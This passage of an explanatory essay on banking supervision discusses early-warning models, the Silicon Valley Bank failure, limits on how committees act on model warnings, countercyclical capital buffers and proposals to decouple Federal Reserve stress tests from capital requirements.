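The case does not test the Federal Reserve's SABR and BETR surveillance models, because they have a $100 billion asset limit and the bank's parent had more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. The stress tests would probably not have exposed the problem. The parent was not due to take one until 2024, and the test scenario was based on post-war recessions, in which, as the Federal Reserve notes, interest rates have typically fallen. Falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

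A good early-warning system might have helped supervisors rank the bank's problems. The 31 findings covered many subjects, and the most important one can get lost in a list that long. A high and rising estimate of the chance of failure could have led supervisors to put interest-rate risk first. But examiners already knew about that risk, so the more direct remedy was a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

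### Putting limits on a warning

A committee can decide, before the first signal arrives, what a signal may be used for. The limits below are an example for a country-level model that has passed validation.

| Decision | What a warning from the model can justify |
|---|---|
| Asking for more data or a deeper staff study | The warning alone is enough |
| Raising the buffer by up to 0.5 points | Enough unless the committee gives written reasons against it |
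| Raising the buffer towards 2.5 points | Needs support from evidence that the model does not use |
| Lowering or releasing the buffer | A low estimate is never enough |
| Setting one bank's capital requirement | Not permitted, because the model contains no data on single banks |

Under the second row, a committee that rejects a signal has to state why, what evidence it relied on, and what would change its mind by a set date. Under full discretion, it could do nothing without explanation. An adequate reason might be "The credit-to-GDP ratio rose because GDP fell, and new lending was flat." A weak one is that conditions feel different this time. Members should also give reasons for following a signal, since a record that explains only rejections would hide cases of uncritical deference.

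The 0.5-point limit is a judgement, meant to keep the cost of a single false alarm low. The Basel Committee estimates that holding half a point of capital for a year costs about 0.05 percent of GDP. If the signal persists and other evidence points the same way, the macroprudential committee can raise the buffer again. The drawback is that this is slow. With 12 months' notice for each step and two quarters between decisions, the fifth half-point would take effect three years after the first decision, so a committee that starts late would need larger steps.

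An authority can also rely less on warnings by requiring banks to hold a positive buffer in ordinary times. Since 2022 the Basel Committee has supported countries that choose to do this, and the Bank of England aims for about 2 percent. The authority can then release this capital in a crisis that no model predicted, and it needs an early-warning system only to help decide whether to raise the buffer further. By the same estimate, a 2 percent buffer has a permanent cost of about 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

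Barr has proposed a stricter limit on how the stress tests are used. Banking Dive reports that he would separate them from binding capital requirements, raise those requirements, and run the tests mainly as a supervisory exercise. Staff could then change the models and scenarios as risks changed, and banks would gain less from gaming them. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants to stop using the tests to set capital and instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. But without automatic consequences, the tests would depend on supervisors to act on the results, and supervisors acted too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank.
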